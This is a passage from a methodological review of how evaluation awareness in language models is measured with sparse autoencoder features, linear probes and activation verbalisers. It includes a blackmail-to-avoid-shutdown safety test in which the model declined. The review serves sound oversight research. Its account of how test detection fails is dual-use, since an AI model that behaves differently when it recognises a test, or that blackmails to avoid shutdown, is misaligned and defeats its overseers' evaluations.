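A label can also pass one check and fail the next. In the search for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate, feature 19127, that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Tan and colleagues conclude that it detects the letters "cat". But in the search for a Portuguese feature, another agent rejected a feature with the same number because it scored 35.33 on an English text that was about buying fruit and didn't contain those letters. Both searches used the same layer and dictionary size, so this is presumably the same feature, and the label "contains the letters *cat*" is wrong too.

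### Features for reasoning and for being tested

Researchers often look for features by comparing two sets of texts. If a feature is much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary prose, they might call it a reasoning feature. But worked solutions also contain many words like "therefore", and a feature that responds only to those words would show the same difference.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proposes a check for this. The experimenters find the tokens that activate a candidate feature most, then add three of them to texts that contain no reasoning, at the start, between other words or in place of some. They measure

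d = (average activation with the added tokens − average without them) / standard deviation

If the average rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 1.6, a large effect for three words. Such a feature would add little to a count of reflective words in the trace. A small d doesn't prove that a feature represents reasoning, because the feature may respond to something the three tokens don't capture, such as numbered steps.

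In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for evaluation-awareness features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, a very small model. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between evaluation and deployment prompts. Most of the top-ranked features appeared to reflect formatting, such as digits and capital letters.

The prompts came from a dataset that varies format and purpose separately, so evaluation prompts can be casual and deployment prompts can look like benchmark questions. These are the average activations of the three features that most favoured evaluation (the dataset has two versions of each kind of deployment prompt):

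| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment | 1.0 and 2.7 | 27.7 and 33.3 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Casual format, evaluation | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment | 46.6 and 13.8 | 37.1 and 44.1 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 topped the list, averaging about 23 on evaluation prompts and 16 on deployment prompts. But it barely activates on benchmark-style prompts, whatever their purpose, and the whole difference comes from one of the two versions of the casual deployment prompts, which scored 13.8. If that version had scored 46.6 like the other, the deployment average would have been slightly higher than the evaluation average.

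Nayan and colleagues say only feature 15800 has a clear meaning, apparently something like "statement". It is much more active for evaluation prompts in the benchmark format but no more active for them in the casual format, so a count of its firings would miss casual tests. Feature 134 is the only one of the three that is more active for evaluation in both formats, but the difference is small, and it is even more active for casual prompts in general. A count of how many of these three features are active could be the same for a casual chat and a benchmark question. Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and a larger model might have cleaner features.

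The same study compared six measures of evaluation awareness across up to 37 open models. One measure was how well a model, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the dataset that separates format from purpose, no model scored above 0.622, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, evidently because it had relied on format.

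Only 1 of the 15 correlations between the six measures was significant. It showed that models better at recognising test transcripts were less easily swayed when someone presented a harmful request as, for example, hypothetical (a correlation of −0.79, and −0.77 after adjusting for model size). Nayan and colleagues infer that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things. They may be right, but with about 34 models a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 in either direction to be significant, so they could have missed moderate relations. Scores close to chance are also mostly noise, which weakens any correlation with them. The results are still a good reason not to substitute one of these measures for another.

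### Random dictionaries and lucky features

A search through a large dictionary will find some features that seem to detect a property only by chance. Suppose a feature ranks 20 texts in a random order, and 8 of them are in Portuguese. The probability that those 8 rank highest is 1 in 125,970, so among 131,072 such features we should expect about one to pick out the Portuguese texts perfectly. Real features give many texts a tied score of zero, which makes a perfect ranking by chance rarer. If an agent selects one feature beforehand and then tests it on 20 new texts, a random ranking has only a 1 in 125,970 chance of being perfect. Sol's perfect score with feature 49607 is therefore much stronger evidence than a perfect score for a feature found by searching the same texts it is scored on.

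Larger dictionaries therefore look better than they are. Klotz and colleagues matched features of image models to human descriptions of the images and subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features changed as they should. Larger dictionaries improved the matching scores but tended to do worse on this second test.

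*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) reports a stricter comparison, using autoencoders in which either the encoder or the dictionary of directions stayed random while the rest was trained. These did 3–8% worse than fully trained autoencoders at classifying text from only five features. Another version, whose random directions could change only slightly during training, reconstructed activations about as well as a standard trained autoencoder and sometimes better.

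The features can still be useful, since even a random direction can carry information about the text, and part of each autoencoder was trained. But a researcher can't cite good reconstruction or classification as evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts. A count of 40 features related to tests would be easier to interpret alongside the count from a partly random dictionary.

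Enkhbayar borrowed a method from statistics to control the number of lucky features. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a *knockoff*, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the property of interest. A model then predicts the property from originals and copies together. Each feature gets a score,

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

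Features that look relevant only by chance should score below their copies about as often as above them. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. The method sets its threshold so that this estimate is at most, say, 10% of the number of features selected.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from a dictionary of 32,768 for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and compared each with a synthetic copy to test whether it helps predict if a film review is positive. The method selected 129 features, of which about 13 or fewer should be false positives on average. This is a better basis for a count than picking features that look right, but the error limit assumes that the copies imitate the features accurately. The copies were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, while many sparse features are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar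 also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal. That doesn't follow, because a feature can carry the signal and go unselected when another feature already supplies the same information.

### Features that change what a model writes

The case for features is strongest where researchers have used them to change a model's output. Tan and colleagues added each candidate feature's direction to Gemma's activations, and a judge rated how strongly the answers to 20 ordinary instructions showed the target concept. The judge also rated unsteered answers and answers steered with a random direction of the same length, without knowing which was which. The steering score, out of 100, is the improvement over the higher of the two baseline ratings. It was 85.00 for feature 41424, 88.75 for 49607 and zero for 68458. When asked to introduce itself, Gemma steered with 49607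 began "Olá! Eu sou Gemma".

The evidence for feature 49607 is unusually good. Sol used its own texts, including difficult ones in related languages, to choose the feature, which then separated 20 new texts perfectly. Steering with the feature produced Portuguese, while steering with the random direction produced none. But the feature activates weakly, with an average rank of about 643 in the dictionary on Portuguese texts, so a researcher who inspected only the 15 strongest features would usually miss it.

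Few features do well on every test. Averaged over the benchmark's 20 search tasks, the best agent's features separated texts nearly as well as the reference features (92.9 against 98.9, where 100 is perfect). The best agent at steering scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the reference features. Strong steering can also damage the output. One feature for property listings scored well, but the judge rated 52.5% of the resulting answers broken or incoherent.

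The added vectors were very large, as in Heidari and colleagues' steering experiment, so the results don't show that a feature matters as much at its normal strength. The experimenters added both features at a strength of 160 at every token, which is roughly 9 times the average activation of 41424 on the eight Portuguese texts (about 18.5) and 30 times that of 49607 (about 5.3). Steering also doesn't show how accurately a feature detects its concept. Feature 41424 makes Gemma write Portuguese, but counting the test texts on which it fires would give 15 Portuguese texts out of 20, when there are only 8.

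## How much of a probe's score comes from the model, and how much from the prompts used to build it?

Researchers can build a probe for any property if they can write one set of prompts that has it and another that doesn't, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they have to search for a feature that matches the property. Many probes for evaluation awareness are *difference-of-means probes*, including the one that Heidari and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts. People compare these probes' scores across models and conclude that some models recognise tests better than others. That conclusion is justified only if the scores depend mainly on the model rather than on the wording of the prompts.

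### The difference between two averages

If a(x) is a model's activation vector for a prompt x at one layer, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the probe direction v̂ and a prompt's score are:

v = (average of a(x) over evaluation prompts) − (average of a(x) over deployment prompts)

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

score(x) = a(x) · v̂

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the averages are (4, 3) for evaluation prompts and (1, −1) for deployment prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the vector (5, 1) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8, and another with the vector (2, 2) scores 2.8.

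Now the researcher rewrites the deployment prompts, and their average activation moves to (4, −2). The difference becomes (0, 5), and v̂ becomes (0, 1). The two new prompts score 1 and 2, so their order has reversed, although the model and its activations for both prompts have not changed.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its best-known set of prompts pairs each question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. The paper tested the resulting probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, and a count of special characters reached 0.598.

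Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not just accidental differences between the prompts. But two sets of prompts can differ in many ways besides length and special characters. The probe also classified some real users' requests as tests when they looked like benchmark maths problems.

### Probes that learn meaningless labels

An older method tests how well a probe can predict labels unrelated to the property of interest. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "pizza" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each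 word's tag.

They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural-network probe is as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech, but it can also memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers, since the first layer appears to represent parts of speech slightly better when only accuracy is considered. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do well on that layer because each word is easy to identify from it.

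*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the language model was untrained. The random-tag control is therefore imperfect, because low selectivity can come from the model's activations as well as from the probe's ability to memorise.

A difference-of-means probe can't memorise in this way, because it only subtracts one average from another. Researchers also usually test it on prompts they didn't use to build it. But the averages still depend on which prompts the researchers chose for building it.

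### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël measured how much the choice of framing affects a probe's direction, using six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined into 36 pairs. The task text was exactly the same in every pair, so only the framings could make the probe direction differ between pairs.

Noël then scored each direction on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. This is common practice, but it can select a layer where the probe ranks the two groups the wrong way round. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists AUROCs for every layer of Phi-3-Medium. The highest is 0.73, but three other layers have an AUROC of 0.22, which is further from 0.5, so this method would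 select one of those instead.

In one comparison, Noël kept an evaluation framing in which human supervisors watch the session, and changed only the deployment framing. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models, with their correlation with model size (on a logarithmic scale):

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
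| A model that serves requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that larger models recognise tests better if the prompts described an agent, but the opposite if they described a private chat. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative.

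With only four models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither +0.94 nor −0.82 would establish a trend. Noël therefore checked whether the slopes were noise by splitting the 400 test prompts into random halves and calculating every slope twice. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. So a framing's slope is fairly repeatable for these four models, but it might differ for four others of the same sizes.

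The directions also depended on the framing. When Noël built two directions from the same framings but different tasks, they were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing.

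Averaging the directions from many framings would be one way to isolate what they have in common, which might be the model's representation of being tested. But the common part might also contain anything else that Noël's evaluation framings share and the deployment framings lack.

All three of Noël's deployment framings in the table mention grading or review in order to deny it. The agent framing, for example, includes "There is no grader in this loop". Real users seldom write like this, so a probe built from their requests might behave differently.

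Noël repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The correlations again had both signs, ranging from −0.62 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 for OLMo-2. But 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2, compared with 58% for Qwen2.5. A researcher who picks one framing at random would therefore usually find that larger models score higher, but would find the opposite 17% to 42% of the time, depending on the model family.

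### How reliable is a comparison between models?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, measures how much a score depends on each choice made in obtaining it. In this case, we can write a score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + framing + test prompts + interactions

A framing that raises every model's score by 0.05 doesn't change their order, but one that raises only one model's score can. When a framing's effect differs between models, there is an *interaction* between model and framing. The model can also interact with the test prompts, and there can be remaining variation that depends on the combination of model, framing and test prompts.

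Suppose a researcher averages each model's score over k framings and n blocks of test prompts. Averaging k independent values divides their variance by k, so the interaction with framings contributes σ²(mf)/k to the variance of the averages. The interaction with test prompts contributes σ²(mt)/n, and the remainder contributes σ²(r)/kn. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance between the models' averages that comes from lasting differences between the models, σ²(m):

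G = σ²(m) / ( σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mt)/n + σ²(r)/kn )

A coefficient of 1 means that new framings and test prompts would give the same ranking of the models, and one near 0 means the new ranking would be almost unrelated to the old one.

Noël divided the 400 test prompts into four blocks. If we set the variance between the Qwen2.5 models to 1, the published figures imply roughly 46 for the interaction with framings, 3.4 for the interaction with test prompts and 31 for the remainder. The formula then gives:

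| Framings | Blocks of test prompts | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 0.85 + 7.75) | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.78) | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.85) | 0.54 |

Adding framings helps, but adding test prompts hardly does, because it doesn't reduce the 46. With unlimited framings, the remaining error would come from the test prompts, so a researcher would need more of both to get beyond 0.54.

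The model accounts for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. This doesn't necessarily mean the probes are bad, because the four models may recognise tests about equally well. Averaged over the framings, their scores differ by at most 0.023, which fits this explanation. But if the models were about equal, good probes would also give them nearly the same score under each framing. In fact, single framings often give them quite different scores, and the models' order changes from one framing to another.

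The model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so 0.8% isn't a general figure for probes. Noël estimates that ten framings would be enough for OLMo-2 to reach a coefficient of 0.80, a conventional standard.

Small technical choices affected the scores too. Noël wrote 12 versions of the calculation, all consistent with the published descriptions of the method. They differ in details such as which layers to include and whether to skip tokens containing only spaces. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

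### What a meaningless direction scores

High scores are easy to get on the 400 prompts used for testing. The examples of tests are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, and the rest are real users' requests. A classifier that Noël trained only on word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "me" a user. So almost any direction that responds to these differences in wording will separate the groups to some extent.

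Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to find out how well a meaningless direction scores. Noël started with the yes-or-no questions about being tested that Archit Manek had used to build probes. For each question, Noël randomly chose whether to subtract the "no" vector from the "yes" vector or the reverse, then averaged the differences. The resulting direction is built from the same activations as the real probe, but neither end of it consistently stands for being tested.

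Noël compared these meaningless directions with Manek's published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's code can format the prompts in two ways, and there is no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. Across the eight comparisons, the average score of the meaningless directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. The 0.5B model's published score of 0.211 was clearly above the average of 0.148 with one format, but hardly above the average of 0.206 with the other. No model's published score was clearly above the scores of its meaningless directions with both formats.

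This may still be consistent with the AUROC of only 0.517 that Nguyen and colleagues had reported for random directions. A random direction is as likely to have an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, so if 0.517 is an average over several random directions, it would be close to 0.5 even if each of them separated the prompts fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the random directions at a single layer, whereas the real probe's result came from the best of 80 layers.

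Noël doesn't conclude that the published probes detect nothing. A probe could score 0.20 because it responds to the model's recognition of a test, while a meaningless direction gets the same score because it responds to lettered answer options. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers who publish a probe's score should also publish the score of a meaningless direction, calculated in the same way.

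### Do larger models recognise tests better?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that probe scores rise with model size along a power law, and that developers could use this to forecast the awareness of future models. They left out Qwen models, whose small versions had unusually high scores, and cited evidence that these models had seen benchmark data in training.

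Manek tested more sizes within each family in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 for the 2B model to 0.660 for 9B and 0.586 for 27B. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B and was 0.730 at 32B.

Noël attributes the disagreement to framing, because both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced. I don't think this follows. Both studies appear to have built their probes from the same 203 yes-or-no questions from Nguyen and colleagues, so the wording of those questions can't explain why the results differ. The studies tested different models, which may be the whole explanation. They may also have formatted the prompts differently. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score was substantially higher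 with the developer's chat template than with two alternatives. Noël's experiment does support the more general point that another set of questions might have given either study a different trend.

Chaudhary and colleagues' main claim, that probe scores rise with model size, holds after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances of a high score by luck. Adjusting for this lowers the correlation between score and size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël couldn't compare the scores with those of meaningless directions, because that would have required running all 15 models. Even if the correlation is real, size accounts for only about 31% of the variation in scores (0.56²), too little to predict one model's score reliably. Noël also reports that two of the released data files seem to have their rows and columns swapped, and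 that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

Manek's other main claim is that the layer with the best AUROC shifts from near the end of the network in small Qwen models (about 97% of the way through at 3B) to near the beginning in large ones (about 3% at 32B). Noël found that AUROC is often almost the same across many layers, so the best layer changes easily. Drawing a new sample of prompts moved it across 26% of the network in a typical model and up to 83% in one. The shift Manek reports is larger than both, so it may be real, but comparing single best layers is weak evidence for it.

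Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from a test or from real use. If the probe scores measured how well a model recognises tests, we'd expect models with higher scores to answer more accurately. Across the 11 models, the correlation between probe score and accuracy was about −0.09. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but only 51% of its usable answers were correct. Probe scores are also only weakly linked to what models write about tests in their reasoning. A model might represent the difference between tests and real use without being able to report it, but this result doesn't support ranking models by their probe scores.

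Noël's study is a preprint by one researcher and used one set of test prompts. Its main figures come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to frontier models. The 36 framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers actually write, so the variance due to framing could be smaller in practice. Even with these limits, the study gives reason not to trust a ranking from a single framing.

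### Benchmark format or being tested?

Most probes for evaluation awareness could be responding to the format of benchmark questions. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and real chat messages of similar length. Another learned from four groups of prompts, in which both tests and ordinary requests came in benchmark format and in casual format. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

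| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone, without benchmark format, left the usual probe's rate at about 0%, so the difference came from the format rather than from formal language.

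The 94.5% figure shows that benchmark format is enough to set off the usual probe, but the probe isn't obviously wrong. A model could reasonably infer from a bare question with four lettered options that it is being tested, wherever the question came from. Devbunova's labels record the prompt's origin, while the probe is supposed to detect what the model represents. To check whether the probe tracks format or the model's recognition of a test, a researcher could keep the lettered options and add that a teacher is checking a draft quiz for spelling mistakes. The probe's score should then fall if it tracks recognition and change little if it tracks format.

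I doubt that the second probe recovered a genuine signal of context, although Nayan and colleagues interpret its results that way. The casual test prompts are opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual, and such lines seldom show that they come from a test. A probe that labels all of them as tests has more likely learned to tell MuTual from chat messages. Both groups of ordinary requests came from the same collection of chats, so the probe could also do well by recognising their typical subjects. It classified none of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as tests, although they are tests too.

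Some probes work on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs of prompts differ in only a few words and contain no benchmark questions, so probes built from them can't have learned benchmark format. At their best layers, these probes still separated MASK prompts from real conversations. In four sets of deception tests, Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a workshop version of their study, takes the probes' success on real prompts as a sign that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment.

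These results count against the idea that every awareness probe detects only multiple-choice format, but other differences remain uncontrolled, such as the drama and role-play in MASK prompts. Matched pairs of free-form prompts would give better evidence. For example, both prompts in a pair could ask for a summary of the same contract, with one user planning to sign the contract tomorrow and the other planning to grade the summary. A researcher could write a hundred such pairs in different styles, build probes from several framings and check whether every probe gives the graded version the more test-like score.

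## Can written descriptions of activations be counted as measurements?

Researchers build a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance. An activation verbaliser doesn't need such a choice, because it describes an activation in ordinary English, and researchers can then count the mentions of a test. This avoids having to choose contrasting prompts, as a probe requires. But the count measures evaluation awareness only if the descriptions are true, and the verbaliser's training doesn't include checking whether they are.

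### How the two models learn

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026 each consist of two language models. Both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation vector in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The *activation reconstructor* reads only this text and outputs a vector. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, both models learn to reduce the loss

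L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always outputs this average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average has an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

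The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. So the verbaliser started by imitating Claude's guesses about another model, and a penalty then kept its writing close to the style of the summaries.

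### Why false statements can reconstruct well

Suppose a text about a Korean king produces the activation (1, 0). The reconstructor outputs (0.6, 0.8) from the vague but true description "a historical text", with a squared error of 0.80. It outputs (0.96, 0.28) from a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty, with an error of 0.08, so training favours the false description.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish words that identify an activation from words that explain what it does. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of that description may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction error only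 as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner began training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore no evidence that a description is even plausible.

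In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so 2% is a lower bound. But reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends more on a description's gist than on its details.

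*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to judge between competing descriptions of an activation. It selected the activation's own description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with a single claim falsified, it selected the original in only 60.2% of 35 cases, about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The experiment assumes that the verbaliser's original text is true. If some of the altered claims were already false, neither version was more accurate and there was no correct choice. Even so, the result is a concern for counts of test awareness, because a single claim about a test can determine whether a transcript is flagged.

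### From descriptions to a rate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 if a grader found a reference to a test in any of 50 descriptions. The hardest part was getting the grader to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. "Consistent with swebench task format" counts as a reference to a test, because SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks, but "Indian chemistry exam format" doesn't.

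Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which leaves about six disagreements. Six could be a large share of the descriptions that referred to a test. If only 12 of the 186 did, the grader could have missed half of them.

The grading rule also counts descriptions that show the model recognised a benchmark question, even if they don't show that it represented its own situation as a test.

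### Three tests on Claude Opus 4.6

Nobody knows which responses Opus 4.6 gave while it recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the count changed when recognition should change.

They first compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of ordinary use. The count's rate on ordinary coding transcripts was 4% (2 of 50), which they took as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

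The noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts. Two were flagged, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate of 6% isn't clearly above the noise floor. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions may have been right about the topic, but that doesn't show that the model thought it was being tested.

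The second test used steering. The researchers subtracted a control prompt's activations from those of a matching prompt which stated that the model was being tested. Adding the resulting vector raised the count on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the count on all six, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model didn't mention tests. They also re-examined older transcripts from nine evaluations in which they had only subtracted the vector. Six of the nine had rates near zero before steering, so they could hardly fall further. In the other three, the count fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

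For the third test, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The count was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing benchmark format or a prompt's artificiality would respond to all three changes in the same way. The objection is convincing for the first and third tests, since the chemistry question lost its lettered options when Claude rewrote it. It is less convincing for steering, because the two prompts used to make the vector were matched. But, as in Heidari and colleagues' steering experiment, the vector may put the concept of testing into the activations, where the verbaliser can detect it.

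### When the model mentions a test and the count misses it

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to have it shut down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never wrote that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

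As mentioned earlier, the count on this evaluation was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in its own text. This was also the only evaluation where that rate exceeded 5%. A model that writes that it's probably in a test is presumably representing this at the time, so the count must have missed some cases. Describing more tokens might not help, since even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remarks didn't refer to a test.

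Transcripts in which a model mentions a test could be used to estimate the count's sensitivity, which is otherwise unknown. A researcher could generate descriptions of the activations at every token during and just after the remark, and record how many refer to the test. If few do, a low count on other evaluations would be weak evidence about whether the model recognised them as tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their measure isn't calibrated, so a count of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. But a fixed sample of 50 tokens is less sensitive in longer responses, so it is safer to compare two versions of one evaluation, with responses of similar length, than to compare different evaluations.

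### Invented details

Descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with that text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

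In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. For four autoencoders that Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. One source text stated that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

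These percentages probably overstate the errors, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next would also lack support in the source. The descriptions were also informative, since a separate model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, based on how well a description helps a model remove noise from the activation. That reward slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it still doesn't compare claims with the source.

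One way to look for the true claims in a description is to delete each claim and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that deleting true claims does more damage because they're usually the closest.

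The second is to look for repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier positions, so they give repeated claims more weight.

Repetition is only partial evidence that a claim is true, because the descriptions at neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The activations come from nearly the same text, and the same verbaliser describes them all. If it has learned to associate dramatic prompts with safety tests, it can repeat that mistake at every token. The evidence that repeated claims are more often true also covers only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's own thinking. The count of aware transcripts doesn't take repetition into account, since one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Requiring references at several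 neighbouring tokens would take it into account, but it would miss brief suspicions.

### Does a description add anything to the text?

Even a true description may only repeat what the model was reading. Information is *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by reading its input and output. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two older kinds of verbaliser convey such information. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into an ordinary language model, and *LIT* does the same after training the model to answer questions about activations.

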